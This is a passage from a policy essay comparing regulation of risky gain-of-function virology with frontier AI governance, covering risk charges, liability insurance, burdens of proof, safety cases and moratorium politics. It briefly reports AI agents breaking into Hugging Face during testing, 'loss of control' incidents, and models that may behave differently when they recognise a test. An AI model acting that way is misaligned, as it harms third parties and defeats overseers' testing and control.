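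Participants in the survey did, however, tend to accept greater risks where the benefits were greater. Voluntariness was only one of nine characteristics studied, which also included how new and how dreaded a risk was. Seventy-six members of a civic group can't represent everyone, but their answers are better evidence of what people would agree to than accident statistics are. Trial and error also can't guide decisions about extinction risks, because nobody would survive to correct the mistake.

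Individual consent is impossible in both fields. Selgelid proposes community consent through public deliberation instead, together with consultation between countries. This is a reasonable substitute when a government can represent the people at risk, but it works less well for people abroad who have no vote on the decision.

### Many small gains against deaths

If AI saved a billion people five minutes a week, it would save about 490,000 years of people's time each year. That is roughly the time that 12,000 people would lose if each died with 40 years left. If we simply add up the time, the two count equally. Many people would find this outrageous, because going without the five minutes is nowhere near as bad for anyone as dying. This is the *aggregation problem*, the question of whether enough small gains to some people can outweigh a very large loss to others.

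The problem is less serious if the same people get the gains and face the risk. If the 12,000 deaths would occur at random among the billion users, each user would accept a 1-in-83,000 chance of death in return for about four hours a year. People accept similar trades when they drive across town for a small saving. But if all the deaths would be among people who don't use AI, those people would bear the whole risk for the convenience of users.

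Someone could reply that 12,000 people will die either way, and that not knowing their names in advance doesn't make their deaths matter less. Hansson has some sympathy with this. He notes that societies spend far more to rescue trapped miners than to save the same number of unknown people through prevention, and that this is hard to justify. In his gas-leak example, sending in the repairman would be unfair because one man would face a 90% risk, whether or not the manager chose him by lot.

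Part of the aggregation problem does not arise with extinction, since nobody would survive to benefit from the work that killed others. The unfairness would be mainly to people who faced the risk without getting much benefit, and perhaps to those who would never be born.

Part of the objection also doesn't apply when the benefits include saved lives, because there are then deaths on both sides of the comparison. This strengthens the case for the ferret experiments, whose expected benefit may be small but consists of lives saved in a pandemic. Most of AI's present benefit is time, convenience and better work. If AI led to new cures, the same reasoning would apply to it.

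Counting the lives saved doesn't completely settle whether a risk is justified, because the people saved may not be the people killed, and many think that causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one. Selgelid discusses the *doctrine of double effect*, which can permit an action with a foreseen harm if the harm is unintended, is not the means to the good result, and is outweighed by that result. Virologists and AI developers don't intend a catastrophe, so the doctrine doesn't automatically forbid their work. But the philosopher Suzanne Uniacke, whom Selgelid cites, argues that scientists are responsible for misuse they foresee and make possible, and must keep the risk of such misuse as low as they can.

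### Putting a price on the risk

In 2007, foot-and-mouth virus escaped from a research site at Pirbright, in England, through badly maintained drains. Nobody had to pay damages because no particular party could be shown to have been negligent. The government paid for the slaughter of animals, farmers lost business and shoppers paid more for food. Farquhar and colleagues use the case to illustrate an *externality*, a cost or benefit that falls on people other than those who choose to carry out an activity. Economic theory predicts that people will take too many risks when others bear the cost.

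One proposal is to add the expected harm to the price of the research. If a project has a 1-in-100,000 chance each year of causing a $10 trillion loss, the charge is $100 million a year. The funder then decides whether the project's scientific merit is worth its ordinary cost plus $100 million, without estimating how many lives it might save. A laboratory that found a safer method would pay less.

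Even with the charge, someone still has to decide whether the knowledge is worth $100 million. But reviewers already compare uncertain benefits with costs when they award grants, and at present they can treat the risk as costing almost nothing. Farquhar and colleagues would increase research budgets to offset the charge, so that it moves money towards safer projects without shrinking science overall.

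The charge depends heavily on who estimates the risk. At $10 million per life, one facility would be charged about $400,000 a year using Fouchier's figures, $164 million using Klotz's, and $20 billion using the lowest figure from Lipsitch and Inglesby. The first charge might have little effect on a funder, but the last would end the research.

One way to set the price is to make laboratories buy liability insurance. *Beyond risk-benefit analysis* (Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar and Snyder-Beattie, 2016), an earlier version of the proposal, recommends that legislatures classify such research as inherently dangerous, so that laboratories are liable for accidents even if nobody was negligent. Liability alone isn't enough, because a university that caused a pandemic would go bankrupt long before it had paid for the damage. An insurer has more money and loses some of it if it underestimates the risk.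 The laboratory should still pay the first part of any claim so that it has a reason to be careful. Farquhar and colleagues also suggest forbidding insurers to raise premiums after a laboratory reports an accident, because laboratories might otherwise hide their mistakes.

The other way is for a public body to estimate the risk and collect a charge in advance. This would also cover misuse, where nobody may be able to prove which publication helped a terrorist. But laboratories and politicians could pressure the assessors, who would have no money of their own at stake.

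Cotton-Barratt and colleagues leave open whether one country should keep the money or share it internationally, which makes a big difference to fairness. In the example, a $10 trillion loss is equivalent to a million deaths, so each of 8 billion people has a 1-in-800-million chance of dying from it each year. At $10 million per life, each person would be owed 1.25 cents a year for that risk, or $100 million in total. Those payments are too small to send to individuals, but the money could pay for disease surveillance and vaccines in countries with weak health systems. If the laboratory's own government keeps it, the charge still discourages risk but does not compensate people elsewhere.

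### Charging AI developers

AI developers have revenue, so they could pay a modest charge themselves. But they capture only part of the benefit they create, since their worldwide consumer revenue is less than a tenth of what chatbots are worth to American users alone.

A full charge could therefore stop work that is worth doing. A model might be worth $100 billion a year to its users beyond what they pay, earn its developer $10 billion in profit, and cause $30 billion in expected harm. Society would gain $80 billion overall, but the developer would withdraw the model rather than pay $30 billion. A government could subsidise the developer for the wider benefit, but it would then have to estimate that benefit, which the charge was supposed to make unnecessary. The problem is smaller in virology because public funders can pay the charge on behalf of everyone who might benefit.

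The loss to users would also be smaller if another model could do nearly the same job. If a safer model gives users $95 billion of the $100 billion benefit and causes only $5 billion in expected harm, charging developers for all the expected harm pushes them towards the better choice.

Even a tiny probability of extinction would produce an enormous charge. If each of 8 billion lives is valued at $10 million, a 1-in-100,000 yearly risk would cost $800 billion a year, more than 50 times the developers' consumer revenue in 2025. A 1% risk would cost $800 trillion, several times the world's annual output. Using American values of life for everyone makes these figures too high, but using lower values for poorer people would make it cheaper to endanger them. Few developers could pay even a tenth of these charges, so the policy would in effect ban any model whose developer couldn't show that its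 risk was extremely low.

### What insurance cannot cover

Insurance can't cover extinction, because nobody would be left to make or pay a claim. Insurers therefore have no financial reason to include that risk in their premiums. Insurance can make developers more careful about smaller disasters, but it doesn't charge them for the risk of the worst one. A public charge avoids this problem because the government collects it before any disaster.

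Even a survivable catastrophe may be too large to insure. Farquhar and colleagues think a pandemic that killed hundreds of millions of people would bankrupt the largest reinsurers, which insure other insurers. They suggest capping liability, but a cap also weakens the incentive to reduce risk. With a $100 billion cap, a 1-in-100,000 yearly chance of a $10 trillion loss adds only about $1 million to the premium, a hundredth of what it would add without the cap. So they still want regulators to deal with the most extreme risks.

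Nuclear power has a system of this kind. The US Price-Anderson Act of 1957 made operators of private nuclear plants liable without proof of negligence and required them to buy as much commercial insurance as they could get. Under later amendments, the companies must jointly cover more than $10 billion beyond that insurance, but don't have to set the money aside in advance. Farquhar and colleagues worry that a large accident could therefore endanger the whole industry. They suggest a safer source of money would be catastrophe bonds, which investors pay for beforehand and lose their money on if the disaster happens.

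Recent proposals for AI mostly concern harms after which someone could still sue. In September 2025, US senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would treat AI systems as products and let people sue developers over defective designs. The European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive in 2025, but the European Union's revised product liability rules, which apply to products sold from December 2026, cover software and don't require proof of negligence. Insurers have been wary, and since January 2026 those in the US have been able to use standard wording that excludes generative AI from general liability policies.

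Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, has proposed that courts make developers pay for the risk of disasters that nobody could insure. When an AI causes a smaller accident that could easily have been much worse, the court would add punitive damages for the larger risk. If such accidents happened once a century and the risk of a $10 trillion catastrophe was 1 in 100,000 a year, a $10 billion penalty for each accident would cost the developer an average of $100 million a year, which equals the expected annual harm from the catastrophe. This works only if smaller accidents come first and the developer can afford the penalty. It also gives developers a strong reason to hide those accidents.

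## Who must prove what, and to what standard

Any charge or penalty for risk depends on someone's estimate of that risk, and the estimates for laboratory work differ by a factor of millions. Governments therefore need rules for deciding when the evidence is thin or inconclusive. People usually call these rules the burden of proof, but the phrase covers three different things:

- The *burden of production* is the duty to supply the evidence on a disputed question.
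- The *burden of persuasion* falls on whichever side loses if the evidence doesn't settle the question.
- The *standard of proof* is how strong the evidence must be before the decision goes one way.

In a criminal trial, the prosecution has both the burden of producing evidence and the burden of persuasion, and must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. A regulator could divide these burdens, for example by requiring an AI developer to run and report every safety test but letting the model go on sale unless the tests showed it was dangerous. The developer would then have the burden of producing evidence, and the regulator would have the burden of persuasion.

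### What a larger benefit changes

Someone who wrongly allows a dangerous activity causes the loss *L*, and someone who wrongly forbids a safe one gives up the benefit *B*. The break-even rule can therefore serve as a standard of proof, under which an activity may go ahead if the probability that it is safe is above

*L*/(*B* + *L*).

With *L* at 10,000 invented units, experiments with a benefit of 1 need a 99.99% probability of safety, and a technology with a benefit of 1,000 needs 90.9%. The second figure happens to match the one implied by the English judge William Blackstone's maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as freeing a guilty one, a court should convict only when the probability of guilt is above 10/11, or 90.9%.

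The legal scholar Louis Kaplow argued in "Burden of Proof" (2012) that the standard of proof should depend on the consequences of both kinds of error, including how people change their behaviour in response. In courts, his main subject, letting claimants win with weak evidence deters more harmful conduct but also discourages harmless conduct by people who fear losing a case they should win. The usual civil standard of "more likely than not" balances these effects only by coincidence. In the formula above, it would be right only if *B* and *L* were equal.

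Approval rules can also deter harmless work. Suppose scientists propose 90 safe projects worth 10 units each and ten dangerous ones that would each do 100 units of damage. A lenient reviewer approves 85 safe projects and five dangerous ones, for a net gain of 350. A strict reviewer approves 60 safe projects and one dangerous one, for a net gain of 500. If the safe projects were worth 30 units each, the lenient reviewer would do better, by 2,050 to 1,700. At the original values, if strict review were so burdensome that the scientists behind 20 of the 60 safe projects never applied, the strict total would fall to 300, below the lenient reviewer's 350. Something like this happened during the 2014 funding pause. NSABB's *Meeting Summary* (2016) records a comment by Ryan Ritterson of Gryphon Scientific that many researchers had stopped work because they didn't know whether the pause covered them.

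Who should supply the evidence depends mainly on who can get it most cheaply, not on the formula. Suppose a test would cost a government agency $20 million but a developer only $1 million, because the developer already has the model, the training records and the staff who wrote the code. Having the developer run the test saves $19 million, whatever the model's benefit. A virology laboratory likewise knows its own accident record and which mutations it plans to make. But it has no special knowledge of how fast a new flu strain would spread through a city or whether the CDC uses its findings, so the government is better placed to investigate those.

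Whoever can most easily supply the evidence often has the strongest motive to make it look good. At the 2016 meeting Tyler John, who worked in the NIH's bioethics department but was speaking for himself, suggested that researchers should have to obtain an independent risk assessment and include its cost in the project's budget. The laboratory would still pay and provide the information, but someone else would estimate the risk.

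A larger benefit can be a reason to ask for more evidence. Suppose an activity has a 5% risk of a catastrophe that would cause a net loss of 10,000 units, and a perfect test could reveal beforehand whether it is dangerous. A technology worth 1,000 units if safe has an expected value of 450 without the test, so it should go ahead even untested. The test would raise that expected value to 950, so it is worth 500 units. Experiments worth 1 unit if safe should not go ahead untested, and testing them would raise their expected value only from zero to 0.95. A test that cost 5 units would therefore be worth buying for the technology but not for the experiments, which it would be cheaper to forbid.

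The burden of persuasion matters most when experts can't agree on a probability. If credible estimates of an AI model's risk run from 0.5% to 20% and the limit is 9.1%, developers lose if they have the burden, because they can't rule out 20%, and critics lose if they have it, because they can't rule out 0.5%. If better tests narrowed the range to between 0.5% and 5%, the developers would win whoever had the burden. The usual reason for giving it to developers is that they can release a wrongly delayed model later, whereas nobody can undo an extinction. This is a good reason when delay does little harm, but a weaker one if people would die waiting for a cure.

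### What virologists have had to show

In 2012 Anthony Fauci, then director of the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, accepted that scientists who believed in the ferret experiments had "the responsibility to address these concerns thoughtfully and respectfully". In *The Fauci factor*, the virologist Simon Wain-Hobson objects that nobody had analysed the risks and benefits before the work began, since the government commissioned Gryphon's analysis only after the controversy.

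In May 2016, NSABB proposed a fuller test that applied only to research reasonably likely to create a pathogen both highly transmissible and highly virulent. A research proposal needed scientific merit and a high impact on its field, and the pathogen it was expected to create had to be one that could arise naturally. The benefits to society had to justify the risks, and there could be no safer method that was feasible and equally effective. The laboratory had to be able to work safely and respond to accidents. The other requirements concerned sharing results, suitable funding, continuing oversight and ethics.

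These principles required evidence of benefit, including marginal benefit, but their rule on alternatives was weak. It excluded a dangerous experiment only if a safer method was "equally efficacious", so a method that supplied 90% of the benefit at a hundredth of the risk would not disqualify the experiment. A reviewer could still reject the project because its benefits didn't justify its risks, but NSABB set no numerical threshold for that comparison. The board concluded that some studies should not be done at all, but it chose general principles over a list of banned experiments so that the policy could cover new kinds of work.

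The US Department of Health and Human Services adopted most of these principles in 2017 for research it funded. But scientists had to satisfy them only if the funding agency referred their proposal to the department's review panel. According to the libertarian magazine Reason (2025), the panel reviewed only a handful of experiments and let almost all of them proceed unchanged. There may have been few dangerous proposals, or agencies with an interest in funding the work may have failed to refer them.

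The Biden administration's 2024 policy was meant to clarify which experiments needed the extra review, but it still left that decision to agencies such as the NIH. Reason reports that the Trump administration suspended the policy before it took effect. Two bills introduced in Congress in March 2025 would have created an independent board to review and approve funding for high-risk research, according to the GAO, the US government's audit office.

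### The July 2026 policy

Under the 2016 principles, a large enough benefit could justify making a dangerous virus. Research that meets the 2026 definition of "dangerous" gets no federal money, and a scientist with a borderline project has to show that it falls outside that definition. The United States Government sets out the procedure:

1. The scientist declares in writing whether the project meets the definition or might do so, and the institution certifies the application under penalty of law.
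2. If it might, the scientist and an institutional panel of at least five experts write an initial risk-benefit analysis. If the agency is considering the project for funding, they add a full assessment and a plan for reducing the risk.
3. An independent review body makes a recommendation, normally within 90 days, and the agency decides.

The threshold for extra review is fairly low. A project meets it if experts would expect one of the listed outcomes "with a non-trivial likelihood", which excludes outcomes that are technically possible but highly unlikely.

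The ban on dangerous work leaves some room for weighing benefits. Research counts as dangerous only if it could have serious negative consequences for society, and a footnote to that phrase calls for weighing those consequences against any contribution to medical countermeasures, such as vaccines and drugs. A reviewer could therefore decide that a study with a large enough benefit isn't "dangerous", which could allow the drug-resistance tests that manufacturers need. But the footnote mentions no other benefits, so it offers little help to someone who, like Casadevall, values an experiment for showing what H5N1 can do.

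The policy leaves unclear how the footnote relates to the ban. The full risk-benefit assessment suggests that benefits can count in favour of a project. But a risk mitigation plan, as defined, must ensure that no dangerous research takes place, so it cannot be a plan for doing such research safely. Reviewers will have to decide whether benefits can change the verdict or only help them choose among projects that already pass.

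The emergency procedure has the clearest requirement to show benefit. Agency heads may request an expedited review of at most 30 days if the potential benefits exceed the potential risks and the work either responds to a declared emergency or is critical to national security. Meeting these conditions doesn't exempt anyone from the ban. The benefit requirement is a weak safeguard because the agency that wants the research judges whether the benefits are large enough.

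Agencies can no longer quietly decide that a project needs no review, as they could under the 2017 rules. They must forward the scientists' declarations to the review body, which may audit up to a quarter of those that report no danger. However, the funding agencies set up this "independent" body, which will include government officials and can only make recommendations. The 2025 bills would have created a board with the power to approve or refuse funding.

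Scientists now have the burden of production and a strong reason to be cautious. They may lose a few months if they flag a harmless project, but they may lose federal funding for five years if they fail to recognise a dangerous one. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, Wain-Hobson welcomes putting the responsibility on the people who know the work best. But if scientists can't tell what the definition covers, the penalties could drive them away from useful research. In 2016 Gryphon's Corey Meyer warned that NSABB's definition might catch someone who only added a fluorescent marker gene to the SARS virus. RAND's *A Standardized Framework for Assessing High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) recommends that agencies adopt an objective, transparent framework with defined criteria that experts and AI systems could use to review projects. Scientists could probably use the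 same criteria to check their own work before applying.

The review body was due by 18 October 2026 and the agencies' guidance by 17 November. As of early December, the government seems to have announced neither. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps every flagged project paused until both are in place. Until then, scientists have a burden of persuasion they can't meet, because there is no review body to hear their case.

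### What AI developers have to show

Recent laws and agreements require AI developers to supply a lot of information, but the developers usually decide for themselves whether a model is safe enough to release.

| Rule | What the developer must supply | Who decides whether the model is safe enough |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for the most capable general-purpose models | Tests, an assessment of large-scale risks and measures to reduce them, security, reports of serious incidents | The developer at first, but the European Commission can later restrict or recall the model |
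| California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act | A published safety framework, a report on each new frontier model, reports of critical incidents | The developer, under its own framework |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Largely the same as in California | The developer, under its own framework |
| Company safety frameworks | Tests for dangerous abilities, and safeguards to match the results | The company's managers and board |
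| White House Accord on Super Intelligence, September 2026 (voluntary) | Internal controls and independent assessments of them | The company |

None of these rules requires a developer to prove that a model will benefit anyone. Some of the required documents must list a model's intended uses, but listing them isn't evidence of benefit. New York's legislature first passed a version of its law that would have forbidden releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That version would have created a standard of proof, but the final law relies on disclosure, as California's does.

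Disclosure still helps, because it lets outsiders compare what a company promised with what it did. The state then has to prove its case after the event. A lawsuit may make developers more careful, but it can't prevent the incident that prompted it. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports the attorney general's claim that there had been 80 incidents involving a "loss of control". The most serious was in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

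Much of the law also applies only from release. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its duties in California and the EU, covers released models but only some models in internal use. OpenAI (2026) says its separate Preparedness Framework includes internal practices that go beyond the law. The Hugging Face agents did their damage during testing, so a developer that waits until release to prove a model safe may be too late.

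Company frameworks have sometimes required more. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an early comparison of three companies, found that all three set conditions for halting development or deployment if their safeguards were inadequate. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025) reports that Anthropic's 2025 policy called for an "affirmative case" that the company had identified the main risks from misaligned models and reduced them to acceptable levels. Anthropic has since rewritten that policy. Under such a policy, the company accepts the burden of persuasion, but it also chooses the standard and judges whether it has met it.

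Drug companies have to prove more than AI developers do. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, describe how the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and its European counterpart require trials of both safety and effectiveness before a drug goes on sale. Patients can't easily tell whether a drug works, whereas daily chatbot users have a fair idea of whether the chatbot is useful. A diffuse benefit would also be hard to prove in advance, because nobody knows most of the uses yet. A general requirement for AI developers to prove benefit would therefore mostly produce paperwork.

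Asking for proof of benefit makes more sense when a developer wants permission to take a larger risk. If a developer had shown that a model carried less than, say, a 0.1% risk of catastrophe, a regulator could approve it without asking what it was for. A developer who could show only that the risk was below 1% would have to prove that the model offered enough benefit beyond what safer models already provide to justify that risk. If a catastrophe would do 10,000 units of harm, the extra benefit would have to be about 101 units.

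### The case for approval in advance

Carpenter and Ezell define *approval regulation* as a system in which a firm must test its product before taking a further step, and a regulator decides from the results whether it may proceed. Because the regulator can refuse, and its standard is usually higher than the firm's own, the firm has a reason to test more than it otherwise would. It also has a reason to be honest, because its profits depend on approval for a series of future products. This probably applies even more to AI, where a model can lose its lead within months.

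Developers could present their evidence in a *safety case*, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The developer must explain why passing a set of tests means the system is safe, as well as list the tests it passed. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) takes "safe enough" to mean that the system poses no unacceptable risk. A safety case can show how large the risk is, but people still have to decide how much risk the benefit justifies.

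On 28 September 2026, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that "structured safety documentation should be required before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". (Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for successful actions.) The company calls full safety cases an aspiration and admits that they are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

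OpenAI's guidelines describe how the company would examine its own evidence. 卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* that the case for a training run must cover how the developers train the model to behave well, contain it and monitor it. Someone from another team looks for flaws and writes a dissent report, and the training team must respond. The case then goes to the chief scientist and senior leaders from research and safety, any of whom can veto the run. The run stops automatically if a priority alert goes unanswered for too long.

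Giving every reviewer a veto makes it less likely that a dangerous run goes ahead but more likely that a safe one is blocked. Suppose each of three reviewers misses 40% of dangerous runs and wrongly rejects 10% of safe ones. If they judge independently, 6.4% of dangerous runs get past all three, and at least one reviewer blocks 27% of safe runs. Colleagues who read the same documents tend to make the same mistakes, so more dangerous runs would get through and fewer safe ones would be blocked than these figures suggest.

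OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before release. Reviewing in stages suits the way the evidence develops. Before training, the case has to rest on containment and what is known about earlier models, because the finished model doesn't exist yet. By release, the developer can test it directly. A single approval before training would therefore rely too much on prediction, but waiting until release would be too late to prevent accidents in training.

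The best argument for giving an outside regulator the final decision is that OpenAI's reviewers all work for the company, whose revenue depends on the outcome of their review. Internal review can stop a release, since OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra. But OpenAI could release GPT-6.1 Sol instead, and the decision would have been harder with no substitute and a rival about to overtake it.

### The case against approval

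Approval takes time, and the testing usually costs more than the regulator's decision. OpenAI says its own requirements already slow its releases. Delay is a much more serious objection for frontier AI than for the ferret experiments, because in the scenarios considered earlier, a month's delay could cost the US economy about $3 billion to $160 billion a year. But the same sums make careful testing easier to afford. If a test costs $50 million and delays a model by a week, the main question is how much it could reveal about the risk.

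The tests are not settled. Carpenter and Ezell note that drug regulators know most of what can go wrong, such as liver damage, and have good statistical methods for measuring it. Nobody has a comparable list of harms for AI. A drug also stays the same molecule after approval, while a developer may update a model and customers may connect it to new tools, so it is hard to say exactly what the regulator has approved. AI does meet one condition, since only a few firms build the most capable models, which makes them easier to watch.

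Even a well-designed test provides little evidence about rare disasters. If a model causes no serious incident in 3,000 independent runs, a tester can be about 95% confident that its failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. Showing that the rate is below 1 in a million takes about 3 million clean runs, and they have to resemble real use. Unlike a patient's liver in a drug trial, a model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently, which is one of the problems OpenAI wants to track.

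OpenAI has since proposed requiring all developers to show adequate safeguards at a series of capability thresholds. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary, notes that the proposal doesn't specify the exact threshold or how to pass the first check. If a regulator required approval before anyone had settled these details, it might have to block everything or accept evidence that proves little. Uncertainty about the tests is a reason to develop them quickly and to start with measurable dangers, but it is not evidence that untested models are safe.

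The regulator may also lack expertise or independence. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) reports that the US centre that evaluates AI models had no permanent leader and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. It had stopped publishing its research, and officials had recently asked its staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that politicians might soften its findings to please the industry, while others hoped the move would bring it more influence and money. An agency in this position could hardly challenge a company that spends billions on a single generation of models, and if it had a veto, its approval might make a dangerous model look safe.

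Outside assessors can supply some of the expertise, but companies control what the assessors see. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November 2026 and linked them to its commitments under the White House accord. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, approves of the choice of assessors but says the terms fall short of Sam Altman's pledge to give them the same access as employees. Apollo Research, one of the four, will have six people at OpenAI for four months. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can disclose that refusal.

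Industry standards raise the same concern. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a safety standards body by early 2027, according to thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. The companies know the technology best, so they should help design the tests. But they may prefer tests that their own models pass or that smaller competitors can't afford. A regulator with its own staff and the ability to commission its own tests would be harder for industry to capture, though more expensive.

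### A promise of benefits is not evidence of safety

A developer who expects a model to cure diseases has reason to ask for a higher limit on acceptable risk. But under the break-even rule, the benefit affects only the limit *p\**, and the developer must still show that the actual risk *p* is below it. If the limit is 9.1%, a model with a 20% risk fails even if its developer is right about the cures.

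A developer's statement is evidence of safety only if the developer would be more likely to make it about a safe model than about a dangerous one. Developers would promise large benefits in either case, because they hope to sell the model and may believe in it. If the estimated risk was 5% before such a promise, it is still 5% afterwards.

Proof that a model's benefits are real can be evidence of danger, because the abilities that make a model useful may also make it harder to control. Suppose a model offers a benefit of 500 units but has a 5% risk of causing a loss of 10,000. The highest acceptable risk is 4.8%, so the model narrowly fails. Tests then show that it is extremely capable, which doubles the benefit to 1,000 and raises the limit to 9.1%. If dangerous models are twice as likely as safe ones to do this well, the risk rises to about 9.5%, so the model still fails even though its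 developer has proved that it is twice as valuable.

Some benefits directly reduce risk. A model might find security flaws before attackers do, and a gain-of-function experiment might lead to a vaccine that makes an escaped virus less deadly. Developers and virologists can count such effects as evidence of safety if they show that the protection works and will be ready in time.

Experience with existing products is also evidence, but only about the risks it could have revealed. A billion people using chatbots every week shows that ordinary use rarely causes a disaster. It is much weaker evidence about the safety of a new model that can act alone for days, just as a good safety record with seasonal flu is weak evidence about the safety of an engineered strain.

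Extinction would be an immense loss, so people should accept less risk of it, but the size of the loss doesn't make extinction more likely. A critic who wants to show that a particular model exceeds the acceptable risk still needs evidence about that model, such as a failed test, an escape from containment or a plausible account of how its safeguards could fail.

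## The politics of a moratorium in each case

Besides a good argument about risk, a halt needs someone who has the power to stop the work and wants to use it. Whether they want to depends partly on who would gain from the halt and who would lose from it.

### Wilson and Olson on who organises

In *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), the political scientist James Q. Wilson sorted policies by whether their costs and benefits fall on a small group or on the public at large.

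| | A small group gets the benefits | The whole public gets the benefits |
|---|---|---|
| **A small group pays** | *Interest-group politics*: two organised sides fight it out, as employers and unions do | *Entrepreneurial politics*: the policy usually fails unless someone rouses the public, often after an accident, as with car safety |
| **The whole public pays** | *Client politics*: the small group quietly gets what it wants, such as a subsidy | *Majoritarian politics*: parties and public opinion decide, as with state pensions |

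In this section, benefits and drawbacks are those of a moratorium. The main benefit is a lower risk of catastrophe, and the drawback is whatever people lose because the work stops.

Mancur Olson (1965) explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* why large groups organise poorly. Each member has little at stake, one person's effort makes almost no difference, and members who do nothing still benefit if the group succeeds. In the modest economic scenario considered earlier, delaying AI progress by a month costs the United States about $3 billion a year, or roughly $9 per person, an amount hardly anyone would campaign over. If five developers shared just a tenth of that loss equally, each would lose $60 million a year, which is easily enough to pay for lobbyists.

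In Wilson's scheme, a moratorium on gain-of-function research is a case of entrepreneurial politics. A few virologists lose their grants, and everyone else gets a slightly lower risk of a pandemic. The public may also lose some protection against natural pandemics, but nobody can say who would have been saved. The scheme therefore predicts that such a moratorium will be rare, will follow an accident, and will weaken as people stop paying attention.

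A moratorium on frontier AI would impose large losses on a few companies and some loss on a billion or more users, so its burden would be both concentrated and widely spread. On Olson's account the users won't organise, but they do vote, and the companies can claim to speak for them. An AI moratorium would therefore probably be harder to achieve than one in virology, and easiest to achieve if it let people keep the tools they already have.

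### The 2014 funding pause

In the summer of 2014, US government laboratories had a series of embarrassing accidents. Careless work at the CDC exposed staff to anthrax, the CDC shipped samples contaminated with H5N1 to another laboratory, and unsecured smallpox samples turned up in a cardboard box at the NIH. The accidents mattered because they showed that respected laboratories made basic mistakes, though none involved an engineered virus, as The New Atlantis' *How Virologists Lost the Gain-of-Function Debate* points out.

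On 17 October the White House stopped new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. Scientific American's *U.S. Suspends Risky Disease Research* attributes the move to renewed lobbying from critics who wanted the work suspended and from others who wanted an assessment without a halt. Lipsitch called the decision "really excellent news". Casadevall called it "a knee-jerk reaction" and saw no real evidence that the experiments were so risky. He also doubted that anyone could predict which mutations were "reasonably anticipated" to make a virus more dangerous, since viruses mutate all the time.

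Officials had to settle that question one project at a time. The US health department (HHS) explained in *U.S. Government Gain-of-Function Deliberative Process and Research Funding Pause* (2014) that the NIH had first identified 18 projects that might qualify and written to the scientists in charge. Some of them called the letters "cease-and-desist" orders, according to GBH's *Scientists Fight For Superbug Research As U.S. Pauses Funding* (2014), and the pause disrupted attempts to develop a small-animal model for MERS. Researchers need such a model to test treatments, so the pause affected work that few critics had complained about.

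The head of a funding agency could exempt research that was "urgently necessary" for public health or national security. The moratorium paused 21 studies in total, 10 of which later got exemptions, according to Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research*. The government had planned 12 months of deliberation, but the pause lasted three years and two months. It ended on 19 December 2017, when the health department adopted a review procedure for research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens.

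Francis Collins, then director of the NIH, said the new procedure was not a particularly significant change. Fouchier hoped to resubmit proposals on H5 and H7 bird flu that had been on hold, and Kawaoka also planned new proposals. CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance* reports that Inglesby would have preferred to see the procedure working before the pause ended. His preference was reasonable because the government gave up its strongest means of pressure before anyone knew whether the reviews would be strict.

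This history fits Wilson's prediction quite well. Accidents gave the critics an opportunity, and the scientists regained permission for nearly half of the paused studies before the pause ended. But it doesn't show that lobbying won the exemptions. Some of them probably corrected a definition that was too broad, and the government had said from the start that the pause would end once it had a policy.

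### Why control of public money worked

The US government didn't need a new law to stop paying for research. It knew where most of the work was happening because scientists had described it in their grant applications. Officials stopped projects funded by government contract. They only asked scientists with existing grants to pause, but those scientists had good reason to comply because they would soon need more money. The pause also affected scientists abroad who depended on American grants, such as Fouchier in the Netherlands.

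At the National Academies symposium held during the pause, Charo compared this kind of control to regulating a factory that pollutes a river. A regulator can inspect one factory closely, but can't do the same for thousands of farms with fertiliser runoff. According to the National Research Council summary, she was concerned that biology was becoming more like the farms, as techniques spread to more people and places.

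Controlling federal funding does not restrict research that needs no public money. In 2014 the White House could only ask privately funded scientists to stop, and in 2017 Lipsitch wanted the halt extended to cover them. The 2026 policy also applies directly only to federally supported research. But institutions that accept federal money for life sciences must also monitor some of their research that has other funding, according to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research*. A company with no federal grants remains outside the policy.

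The 2014 pause also missed some publicly funded work. The nonprofit EcoHealth Alliance studied bat coronaviruses with NIH money and passed some of it to the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China. Officials applied neither the pause nor the 2017 review to this project. Ralph Baric, a virologist who worked on it, has suggested that the experiments didn't count as gain-of-function because the virus could already attach to human cells. Whether or not that reasoning was sound, a funding ban covers only the work that officials recognise as dangerous.

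Frontier AI has few developers, and they need enormous data centres that are hard to hide, so the US government could easily find the work. But with no grants to withdraw, it would have to pass a law or use some other power over private companies to stop the work, and the companies could fight this in Congress and in court.

### How Covid-19 changed the argument

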